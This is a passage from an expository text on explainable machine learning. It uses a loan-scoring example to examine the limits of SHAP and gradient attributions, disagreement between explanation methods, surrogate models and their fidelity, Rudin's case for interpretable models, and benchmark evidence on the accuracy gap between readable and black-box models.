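Both models have an average score of 0.5, and both give 0.7 to the applicant with an income of 50. SHAP and integrated gradients are complete, so with only one feature the attribution to income has to be the whole gap between the score and the average,

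f(x) − average of f = 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2

in both models. Yet a rise in income to 60 would lift the score to 0.9 in model A and cut it to 0.5 in model B. The attribution compares this applicant with the average applicant, and it contains no information about which way the score would move.

An attribution of zero is just as easy to misread. In model A, an applicant with an income of 40,000 euros gets zero because her score equals the average, although each extra thousand euros would add 0.02 to her score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example from a study of cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

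### The impossibility theorem

Real models have many features, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the way a method divides the total among them need not carry more information than the attribution in the one-feature example. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), it gives feature j the attribution it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. Together with completeness, this fixes the attribution at fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ, as in the one-feature example.

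They treat the reader's task as a hypothesis test. The reader has two hypotheses about the model near the case, for instance that the score rises with income (the null hypothesis) or that it falls (the alternative). She looks at the attributions and decides whether to reject the null. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and someone who always rejects gets 0 and 1. The theorem states that with a complete and linear method

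specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

whatever rule the reader follows. Guessing already achieves equality.

The theorem holds only if the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways within a chosen distance of the case and then continue in straight-line pieces beyond it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but weighted sums are not. Some of the baseline must also lie outside the chosen distance.

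The proof changes the model only far from the case being explained. Suppose that model A gave the two lowest earners 1.2 each instead of 0.1 and 0.3. The average would rise to 0.9, and the attribution for the applicant with an income of 50 would become −0.2, although no score for incomes between 40 and 60 had changed. Changes like this can produce any attribution for any local behaviour, so the attribution cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses.

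Two common uses of attributions are tests of this kind. An applicant seeking recourse, meaning a change in her own circumstances to get a better decision next time, needs to know whether scores are higher just above her current income or just below it. A developer looking for spurious features needs to know whether a feature affects the output at all, for example whether a watermark affects the output of a model that reads X-rays. SHAP and integrated gradients are not guaranteed to do better than guessing in either case.

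A worst-case guarantee is a demanding standard, since a lender may never use a model as awkward as B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result for a simple family of one-feature models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, and for baselines in a stated range, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in between a quarter and a half of the models.

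The gradient is more reliable for very local questions. It uses no baseline, so it correctly shows whether the output reacts to a small enough change in a feature, but not how small that change has to be.

### Tests on eight datasets

The same study used five tables of data, including one of credit approvals, and three collections of images to test whether real networks are as difficult as the theory allows. It trained ten neural networks on each dataset and took 20 test cases. It then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how each network responded, and checked whether the attributions predicted that response.

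SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

The recourse experiment probably understates what a careful reader could learn from an attribution. Under its rule, a high attribution means that raising the feature would raise the output, which fails even on the bank's formula. The refused applicant's income has a SHAP value of −0.2, yet a higher income would improve her score. If she also knew that her income was 10 thousand below average, she could divide −0.2 by −10 to get the correct weight of 0.02.

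Consistent with this interpretation, integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum than when it was the average. No case lies below the minimum, so with that baseline the attribution has the same sign as the average slope along the path. Still, published applications interpret attributions by their sign and size, so the experiment tests a real practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly instead. To find out whether a feature matters, a program draws n values of it at random near the case, submits them and looks for a change in the output. It never reports an effect where there is none. If the output cannot change faster than L times the change in the input, the program detects an effect of size ε within a distance δ with a probability of at least

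1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that might act together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, the paper's estimate is roughly 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%. A developer can run that many, and so can an auditor with black-box access. The applicant usually can't query the bank's model, although the bank could run the queries for her and send her the scores at several incomes.

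### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau's theorem concerns complete and linear methods. Günther and colleagues consider many kinds of explanation and ask whether the reader learns anything about other cases that the prediction alone did not show.

They represent the reader's background knowledge as a class of possible models. Once she knows the prediction for her own case, she can discard every model that predicts something else. The explanation then lets her discard every model that does not fit it. The explanation is informative if this second step limits what the model could predict for other cases. More exactly, for a large enough random sample of other cases, there must be some chance that some model left after the first step makes a set of predictions on the sample that no model left after the second step makes.

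If the refused applicant knows that the bank uses some weighted sum of income and debt, her score of 0.2 is compatible with infinitely many formulas. If the bank adds that the slopes are 0.02 and −0.05, only one formula remains, and she can calculate anyone's score. But if she knows only that the score changes smoothly, the slopes don't rule out any set of scores for any list of other applicants, because a smooth model can have these slopes exactly where she is and bend away immediately. The slopes wouldn't help even if she also knew that the score always stays very close to a weighted sum, because tiny ripples in the score can have any slope.

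The other methods follow a similar pattern. In the table, a model is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is | Informative if the reader knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable, even with a limit on the slope | Differentiable, with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
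| SHAP (interventional) | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Perfect anchor | – | A tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | A tree of limited depth, or a Lipschitz function if the provider also reports the counterfactual's score |
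| Strong counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function |

The result for SHAP is surprising because SHAP averages over the whole population. It holds for the interventional version because the applicant's attributions depend only on the overall average and on the scores of real or hypothetical people who share her exact income of 30 or her exact debt of 10. A deep tree can put each other applicant on a list into a separate tiny compartment that contains nobody with that income or debt, then give those applicants any scores without changing her attributions. A tree with at most K splits on any path has at most 2ᴷ compartments, so it cannot do this for a long enough list.

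This argument holds only if the features vary continuously. If the bank rounded all amounts to the nearest thousand, many applicants would share a value with her. That case is closer to one the paper covers in another result, where SHAP is informative for models that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid, provided every combination of values can occur.

Under this strict definition, an anchor with a precision of 0.97 is uninformative because the 3% of exceptions could include any applicant the reader asks about. A loan officer who knows that the bank refuses 97% of the people a rule covers can still reasonably predict that the next one will be refused, though he can't rule out an approval. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work, so their negative results rule out certainty but not reasonable guesses.

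A weak counterfactual shows the model's decision at only one point. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, an income of 45 could be enough for the loan while an income of 46 is not. A strong counterfactual is more useful because everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is must get the same decision she did, but search programs may miss it.

The theorems show that when a single explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is also uninformative (for anchors, as long as they don't overlap). Better presentation can't supply the missing information either.

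There is some evidence that trained models behave better than the worst member of their class. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuilt models' predictions from their explanations. They turned the SHAP or LIME values for many training cases into one curve per feature, added up the curves and compared the totals with the model's outputs on unseen data. As a control, they applied the same smoothing directly to the outputs, without using any explanation, and this did worse than every explanation method. Many explanations together can therefore reveal a good deal about a model's typical behaviour, but they give no assurance about any one applicant.

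### When explanations disagree

Different explanation methods often suggest different conclusions about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Almost all of them routinely used several methods on one prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements between methods. They were troubled when explanations differed in the top features, their order or their signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The data scientists didn't expect the numbers to match, since LIME reports weights and SHAP reports shares.

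The researchers then compared six methods. One of their models was a neural network trained on data from COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches of pixels (a correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 on single pixels. The researchers also asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

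Some disagreements between methods arise only because the methods measure different things. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined the effect of giving a model ages in bands instead of exact numbers. Changes in SHAP's attribution to age correlated with changes in the prediction, at 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME the correlation was about 0.10. One would expect this because LIME's attribution is a slope, and its constant term can absorb a shift in the overall level of the predictions. But LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's, so noise may account for part of the difference in correlation.

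Sarpong and Commey regard it as a more serious sign of instability if one method's ranking changes between runs with the same settings, which can happen with SHAP. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran it on the same models and people, each time drawing a new sample of 100 other people to fill in the unknown features. In one run, the top three reasons for a loan refusal were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. The model was highly confident of this refusal, so the explanation can be unstable even when confidence in the prediction is high.

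The size of the problem depends on the data. For one type of neural network on a large set of credit records, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual leading feature ranked first about 96% of the time. Replacing the random sample with a compressed summary of the population made the results more stable, but they often differed from results computed on the full population.

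Hwang and colleagues advise providers to report how explanations vary across repeated runs. One of their experiments took about 24 hours for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds each, so a lender could easily repeat the explanation several times for a disputed decision.

Even a perfectly stable explanation describes only one model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models of different types, such as tree-based and linear ones, that made the same predictions. Across 24 datasets, the correlation between their SHAP rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. Each ranking may be correct for its own model. An applicant who is told that her income mattered most learns about this bank's model, but another model that would also refuse her might rely mainly on her debt.

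Selbæk and Hammer found that some established measures of explanation quality are unreliable, which makes it harder to settle disagreements between explanations. When they deliberately damaged explanations, the measures that reward simplicity gave the damaged versions better scores. In their own test, the best method depended on whether the features were related to each other. SHAP did best on real data with related features. With independent features, it was slightly worse than partial dependence curves, which show the average output as one feature varies. *GRANITE* (2026) also traces disagreement to related features and interactions, and searches for regions of the data where explanations agree.

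### Explanations as leads to follow up

Günther and colleagues still consider local explanations a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may not be a serious problem. A developer can usually test the conclusion before acting on it. For example, LIME's output was a hint that the atheism classifier relied on the word "Posting", and a developer could test this by deleting the word from some messages and seeing whether the predictions changed.

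*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a model. *XALIGN* (2026) describes disagreement between explanations as a source of insight. For example, if SHAP gives income a large attribution while the gradient for income is zero, the score may be flat near this applicant and steep elsewhere. A few queries to the model would show whether this is true.

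The refused applicant cannot do this, because she has only one explanation and no access to the model. She may have to use that explanation to decide whether to repay a debt or look for better-paid work. She can rely on it only if the bank also supplies some assurance.

### What would make an explanation safe to reason from

The positive theorems indicate what to add: a limit on how abruptly the model can behave. Suppose that the bank tells the applicant the slope for income, 0.02, and guarantees that this slope changes by at most 0.002 for each thousand euros of income. If her income rises by d thousand, her score then changes by

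0.02d ± 0.001d²

An extra 5 thousand of income would add between 0.075 and 0.125, and any increase of less than 20 thousand is certain to help. But the guaranteed gain is never more than 0.1, and she needs 0.3. She can therefore trust the direction of the advice, but she can't be sure that a higher income will get her the loan.

For a counterfactual, the bank needs to limit how fast the score can change and report the score at the counterfactual. Suppose it tells her that an income of 50 with the same debt would have scored 0.6, and guarantees that the score changes by at most 0.06 for each thousand euros of distance. Everyone within 1,600 euros of that point would then also get the loan. This counterfactual is safer to act on than an income of 45, which is a smaller change but scores exactly 0.5 and leaves no margin.

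If nobody can prove such a limit, sampling can provide a weaker assurance. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, start with the features that an explanation picks out, add a few others at random and count how often the model's prediction stays the same. In one example, the parts of a photograph that LIME selected were enough for the model to predict a loggerhead turtle, but with three more parts it predicted a coral reef. To estimate how often the prediction holds to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the method needs

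N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples, regardless of the size of the model. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, that is 738. The result shows how firmly the selected features support this one prediction, and it does not extend to other people's cases.

Guarantees like these are useful only if they are true, and the applicant would normally have to trust the bank on that. Günther and colleagues also stress that an informative explanation may not be helpful, since it may restrict the model in ways that nobody can use. They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data. A bank that can give strong enough guarantees might therefore be able to use a model that people can read directly. But this kind of simplicity doesn't guarantee that a model is readable, because even an unreadable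 function of hundreds of inputs can satisfy every limit above if it is smooth.

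## Can a whole model be made intelligible?

A local explanation covers one applicant, but a loan officer or bank supervisor usually wants to know how the model treats applicants in general. To show them, the bank can either keep the complex model and describe it approximately or replace it with a model that people can read.

Suppose the bank now uses a neural network that makes the same decisions as the old loan formula, except that it refuses everyone who lives in one district. Nobody wrote this rule down, because the network learned it from past decisions. Of 1,000 applicants, the formula would approve 600. Fifty applicants live in the district, and the formula would approve 30 of them, so the network approves 570.

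### Surrogate trees and rule lists

To build a surrogate model, a developer:

1. collects inputs, such as past applications;
2. runs the complex model on them and records its decisions;
3. trains a simple model to predict those decisions, not what the applicants later did;
4. compares the two models on new applications.

The simple model can be a decision tree or a set of if-then rules. Mittelstadt sees it as a tool people can use to derive explanatory statements about the original model, not as an explanation itself.

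The last step measures fidelity. For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity is the share of applicants on whom the two models agree. For scores, developers often use

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²

where f is the complex model, g is the surrogate and f̄ is the average of f's scores. A value of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than giving everyone the average.

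Suppose that the developer's surrogate for the network turns out to be the old loan formula:

| Applicants | Number | Same decision from both models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the district | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| In the district | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

The surrogate omits the district rule despite its high fidelity of 97%. All 30 of its errors are approvals for residents whom the network refuses.

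Ordinary choices can lead to this result. If the developer keeps a rule only when it raises fidelity by at least five percentage points, the district rule is left out because it adds only three. If the inputs don't include the district, the surrogate can't find the rule. If the test applications come from other cities, the measured fidelity is 100%. A provider could also make these choices on purpose, which is a problem for audits.

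A surrogate can also be wrong because its form doesn't suit the original. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that each split in a decision tree uses a single feature. But the loan formula uses income and debt together, so the highest debt it allows rises from 8 at an income of 40 to 12 at 50 and 16 at 60. A tree can only approximate this sloping boundary with steps, and adding steps improves the fidelity but makes the tree harder to read.

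A surrogate can have high fidelity without using the same features as the original model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in American data, so a surrogate that uses race might imitate the model well and wrongly suggest that the model uses race too. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and accused the tool of depending on race. COMPAS may depend nonlinearly on age, in which case the race term could have compensated for the linear model's poor fit to age.

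### Summaries of one feature at a time

Other global methods don't imitate the model but summarise the role of each feature. To find the partial dependence on income at the value v, a program sets everyone's income to v, leaves their other features alone, runs the model and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of applicant i)

For the original loan formula and an average debt of 8, this gives the line 0.5 + 0.02 × (v − 40).

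For the network, a partial dependence plot for the district makes the rule obvious, because the approval rate is 60% if everyone lives elsewhere and 0% if everyone lives in the district. The plot for income doesn't reveal the rule. If residents have much the same finances as other applicants, the rule lowers the curve by a twentieth at every income, for instance from 80% to 76%, and nothing in the curve's shape suggests a district. To find the rule, the reader has to think of plotting the district, which may be one of hundreds of possible graphs.

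Averaging can also hide interactions. Suppose that for each thousand euros of income, a model adds 0.02 to the score of an applicant who is an employee and subtracts 0.02 from the score of one who is self-employed. If half the applicants are in each group, the average curve for income is flat, although income affects everyone's score. Drawing a separate curve for each applicant would reveal the two groups.

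Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose a model deducts 0.3 when someone's debt exceeds their income, and the data contain five people with incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 and debts of half those amounts. The deduction applies to none of them. But to compute the curve's value at an income of 20, the program combines that income with all five debts, two of which (25 and 30) are larger than 20. These two combinations lower the curve by 0.12 at that point, although they match no one in the data.

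Accumulated local effects avoid such combinations. The method divides incomes into intervals, such as 20 to 30. For the people in each interval, it keeps their real debts and calculates how much the output changes when income moves from the bottom of the interval to the top. It then averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from one interval to the next. In the example, the people in the lowest interval have debts of 10 and 15, so the deduction never applies. Because the method still averages, opposite effects can cancel out. The full curve also joins changes measured on different people, so it may not describe what would happen to anyone whose income rose from 20 to 60. A developer who wants to know how the program would handle very unusual applications may prefer partial dependence.

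Permutation importance ranks features by how much the model's accuracy depends on them. The program shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant receives someone else's value, and measures how much the error rises. The result doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. It can also understate the importance of features that overlap. If a model uses both income and tax paid, shuffling one may raise the error only slightly because the other carries most of the same information.

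More seriously, permutation importance can miss a feature that only makes the model unfair, because it measures how much each feature helps the model to be right. The district rule is an example. Suppose residents who pass the formula repay their loans as reliably as anyone else who passes. The network turns away the 30 residents who pass. Shuffling gives the district's label to 50 random applicants, about 30 of whom pass, so the network still turns away about as many good borrowers. The error hardly changes and the district gets an importance of about zero, even though living there guarantees a refusal. If the program counted changed decisions instead of errors, it would find about 57 in 1,000.

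Another common summary averages the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset. In this example, an approval by the network counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the formula's verdict and the district are treated as two unrelated features. For a district resident who passes the formula, SHAP attributes −0.76 to the district and +0.19 to the verdict. But the average absolute values over all 1,000 applicants are 0.06 for the district and 0.46 for the verdict, so a bar chart of them makes the district look minor. A chart with a dot for every applicant would show 30 dots far from the rest, and a reader would probably ask who those people were.

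### Models that people can read directly

If the bank used an interpretable-by-design model, such as a rule list, nobody would have to search for the district rule. It would appear on its own line: "if the applicant lives in this district, refuse".

A points score adds up a few whole numbers. Rudin's example predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It adds one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 points, a predicted risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a predicted risk of 26.9%. An algorithm chose the features and points from data.

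Rule lists and sparse trees, which are trees with few branches, come from a similar trade-off. The algorithm looks for the model that minimises

error + λ × size

where the size is the number of rules or leaves. With λ = 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but an algorithm called CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking each one. For data from a county in Florida, it found the best list in under a minute. The list has three rules, about age, sex and prior offences, and Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

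A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + …

These models are much more flexible than weighted sums because their curves can bend. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that in a linear model, predicted crime must change with age at a constant rate, while in an additive model it can fall and then level off. A reader can see the whole model in one graph per feature. Because the model only adds the effects together, each partial dependence curve has the same shape as the model's own curve and hides no interactions. Explainable boosting machines, a widely used type, build the curves from many small trees and usually add some terms for pairs of features, though these terms are harder to read.

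Galinkin (2022) warns in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* that even the most interpretable models assume a stable process behind the data, and that the usual interpretation of their weights fails when that process changes.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin wants organisations to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her best-known argument is that explanations "must be wrong", because a surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate with 90% fidelity gives a wrong account of one case in ten, and Rudin concludes that people can't trust such an explanation, or the model behind it.

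The first half of this argument is sound, but the conclusion holds only if the reader can't tell where the errors are. Someone who knows that the formula matches the network perfectly outside the district can rely on it there. The argument also doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, observe that a program can compute a counterfactual exactly, since it is a single alternative case and not an approximation of the model. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change on paper may not be the smallest for the person concerned.

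The district example does support the practical side of her advice. If residents repay as reliably as others, the formula is a better lending model than the network, because it accepts 30 people whom the network rejects for no good reason. The formula is misleading as an explanation of the network, but the bank would be better off replacing the network with it.

Rudin also argues that an explanation can be accurate and still leave out too much. Maps of the image regions that a network used for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked nearly the same, so they did not show why the network chose one label over the other. People also have to combine a model's output with facts it doesn't use. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see this may not know to consider the seriousness separately. Long questionnaires also lead to typing errors. If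 each of 130 answers has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error.

Some of these points are objections to a model's secrecy or length more than to its complexity. Rudin herself notes that COMPAS would probably qualify as an interpretable model if its owner published it.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's advice costs little only if a readable model can be about as accurate as a complex one. Her reason for expecting this is the Rashomon set, the many models that fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a film by Akira Kurosawa in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

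R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where F is the class of models under consideration, L is the error on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error and θ is a tolerance. If the best model is wrong about 20% of past loans and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong about at most 21%. These models may disagree about individual applicants, which can help someone who contests a refusal.

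The argument is that when data are limited, many models often perform about equally well. A large set of such models contains many different ones, some of which simple functions can closely approximate, so it probably contains a simple model too. Rudin adds that noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs can't fully determine, tends to enlarge the set. Complex models generalise poorly from noisy data, so analysts move to simpler classes, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well.

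Part of this is a theorem. The set contains a simple model if it includes every model within a distance δ of some complex model, and the simpler class has a member within δ of that complex model. The second condition may fail. For example, a tree with three splits can't closely approximate a function that depends on interactions among thousands of pixels.

Semenova and colleagues also suggest an easy test, which is to run several standard algorithms on a dataset. If they perform about equally well, the dataset's Rashomon set may be large, and the harder search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. On all 52 datasets they examined, allowing more complex models reduced the training error at first and then made little difference.

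### How large is the accuracy gap?

Early evidence on credit favoured Rudin. In 2018, FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model she had helped build won a prize. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven types of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. But Kruschel and colleagues had finished a first version by September 2024, before the current tabular foundation models came out.

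A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of datasets, most of them artificial. It makes predictions for a new table by using the labelled rows as examples, without further training. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) compares such models with older methods. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give recent results for 99 methods on 51 datasets, including these:

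| Method | Type | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Readable | 988 | 33.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Readable | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| CatBoost | Many combined decision trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |

Elo ratings reflect how often one method beats another; a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 91%, according to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026). By the same formula, CatBoost should beat the explainable boosting machine about 70% of the time, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat it about 97%. All the ratings except TabPFN-3.5's are for tuned combinations of several models. A single tuned configuration of the boosting machine is easier to read than a combination and scores 1,220.

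The last column matters more to a lender than how often a method wins, because a method can win often by tiny margins. It shows how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. Judging from these figures, the boosting machine's error is roughly 5% higher than CatBoost's and 16% higher than TabPFN-3.5's. In relative terms, it is slightly behind conventional tree ensembles and noticeably further behind the newest models. The linear model does far worse than the boosting machine, which supports Rudin's view that people who consider only linear models exaggerate how much accuracy a simple model loses.

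The results are harder to reconcile with the claim in Rudin's 2025 essay that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. Foundation models now lead on standard tables, many of which contain noise. Still, averages over 51 datasets are weak evidence about any one of them. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared the foundation model TabPFN-3 with two kinds of tree ensemble on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 was ahead on four and behind on four, mostly by less than three points. One would expect such close results if the Rashomon sets were large, although the comparison included no readable model to confirm this.

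For lending, the benchmark may also overstate the advantage of foundation models. A bank fits its model to past applicants and applies it to future ones, often under different economic conditions. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) reports that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do best on data split by time, on groups missing from the training data, and on very large tables. Those networks are also black boxes, so this doesn't show that a readable model would match a foundation model.

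A bank can't simply pick the best interpretable method from a ranking either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were the most accurate at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently the most accurate, and a dataset's properties didn't predict which one would be. Methods that enforced short models also took much longer to train.

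Some researchers are trying to narrow the gap with new designs. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that beat other interpretable models on nearly all of its datasets and matched or fell slightly below the tree ensemble XGBoost. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a foundation model that is about as accurate as others of its kind and makes each prediction as a visible weighted average of known outcomes. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most towards a decision, but not how the neural network that sets the weights judges two borrowers to be similar. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that uses a complex model to choose which interactions to include in a readable one.

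On current evidence, a readable model is usually somewhat less accurate than a black box on tabular data, and the difference has to be measured on the data in question. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This would let a regulator compare the two and force the organisation to try the readable option.

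For images and text, the gap is much wider. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both fields, and attributes this to the lack of noise. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving. Her earlier paper offered a partial alternative for images, a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might identify a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples, and its prediction is a weighted sum of those similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. However, the reader sees only the last stage of the computation, and has to trust that the parts the network scores as similar would also look similar to a person.

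### When a false account gives understanding

Where a black box is much more accurate than an interpretable model, people who want to understand it have to rely on approximations. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these with scientific models. Newton's physics breaks down at very small and very large scales, but it is useful to engineers because they know where it breaks down. An approximation of an AI model involves the same compromise between simplicity, breadth and accuracy.

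Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, Mittelstadt and colleagues divide a model's properties into those known to match the real system, those known not to match, and those nobody has checked. The loan formula matches the network outside the district and fails inside it. For applicants unlike any in the data, perhaps people with very high incomes, nobody knows whether it matches. An expert who knows these limits can use the formula to answer "what if" questions. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that approximations are as useful to the people being decided about, who rarely learn what the limits are.

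Philosophers disagree about how much falsehood an explanation can contain. Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that requiring explanations to be strictly true is an impossible standard for many machine learning models. Páez proposes aiming for understanding instead, and considers approximate models the best way to understand a complex model as a whole. The quality of an approximation depends partly on who uses it and for what.

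In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher responds to the objection that a surrogate works completely differently from the original model and so only rationalises its behaviour. Fleisher argues that explanation methods can provide genuine understanding in the same way as scientific models that contain idealisations, which are deliberate distortions. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that exert no forces on each other, but it still helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure.

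Emily Sullivan agrees in *SIDEs* (2024) that falsehood itself is not the problem, but cautions that a distortion may not be a successful idealisation. Physicists have worked out when they can safely ignore the forces between molecules, and explanation methods need a comparable evaluation. Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations currently fall short.

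Sullivan's demand seems right, because whether a distortion is harmless depends on the question being asked. Suppose the network's score curves slightly with income and the surrogate uses a straight line instead. A loan officer who wants to know how income compares with debt loses almost nothing. But the surrogate also omits the district rule, and for a resident of the district, that rule alone decides her case. Someone who shows her the formula as the reason she was refused deceives her, even if they quote its 97% fidelity correctly.

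### What makes an approximation acceptable

The provider first has to state the approximation's domain, meaning the cases it covers. For the loan formula, this might be applicants outside the district with incomes between 20 and 80, assessed by the current version of the network. The provider has to establish the domain by testing. If nobody has compared the formula with the network on incomes above 80, the provider can't assume that the formula holds there.

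Fidelity also has to be reported for each relevant group, along with the kind of error. "97% overall, 40% in the district, and every error is an approval of an applicant the network refuses" is far more useful than "97% overall". A random sample may contain too few people from a small group to give a reliable figure. Among 200 applicants, only about ten would come from the district, so the 40% estimate could easily be off by 30 percentage points. But measuring fidelity requires only the network's outputs, not real loans, so the bank can submit as many invented applications from the district as it needs.

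Finding a group that nobody has thought of is harder. Since the formula is wrong for 3% of applicants, a random check of 99 people has a 95% chance of including at least one error. The developer can then collect more errors and train a small decision tree to predict where they occur. If the district is among the tree's inputs, it will stand out because all the errors come from there.

Finally, the approximation has to suit its reader's purpose. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes an "approximation dilemma", in which an account has to be simple enough for its audience without oversimplifying the model's essential features. The essential features differ between readers. The formula is a good guide for a loan officer who handles applications from other districts, provided the officer knows where it applies. It is useless to an auditor checking for discrimination by place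 of residence.

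## Do explanations improve people's understanding in experiments?

Researchers test whether an explanation works for its readers by showing participants a model's outputs, giving some of them an explanation, and comparing how well the groups do. The results depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

### Five measures of understanding

With the original loan formula, which approves anyone who scores at least 0.5, an experiment could use any of these measures:

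| Measure | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting an output | Will the model approve an income of 42 with a debt of 9? | No, the score is 0.49 |
| Predicting the effect of a change | What if the debt fell to 8? | It will approve, with a score of 0.54 |
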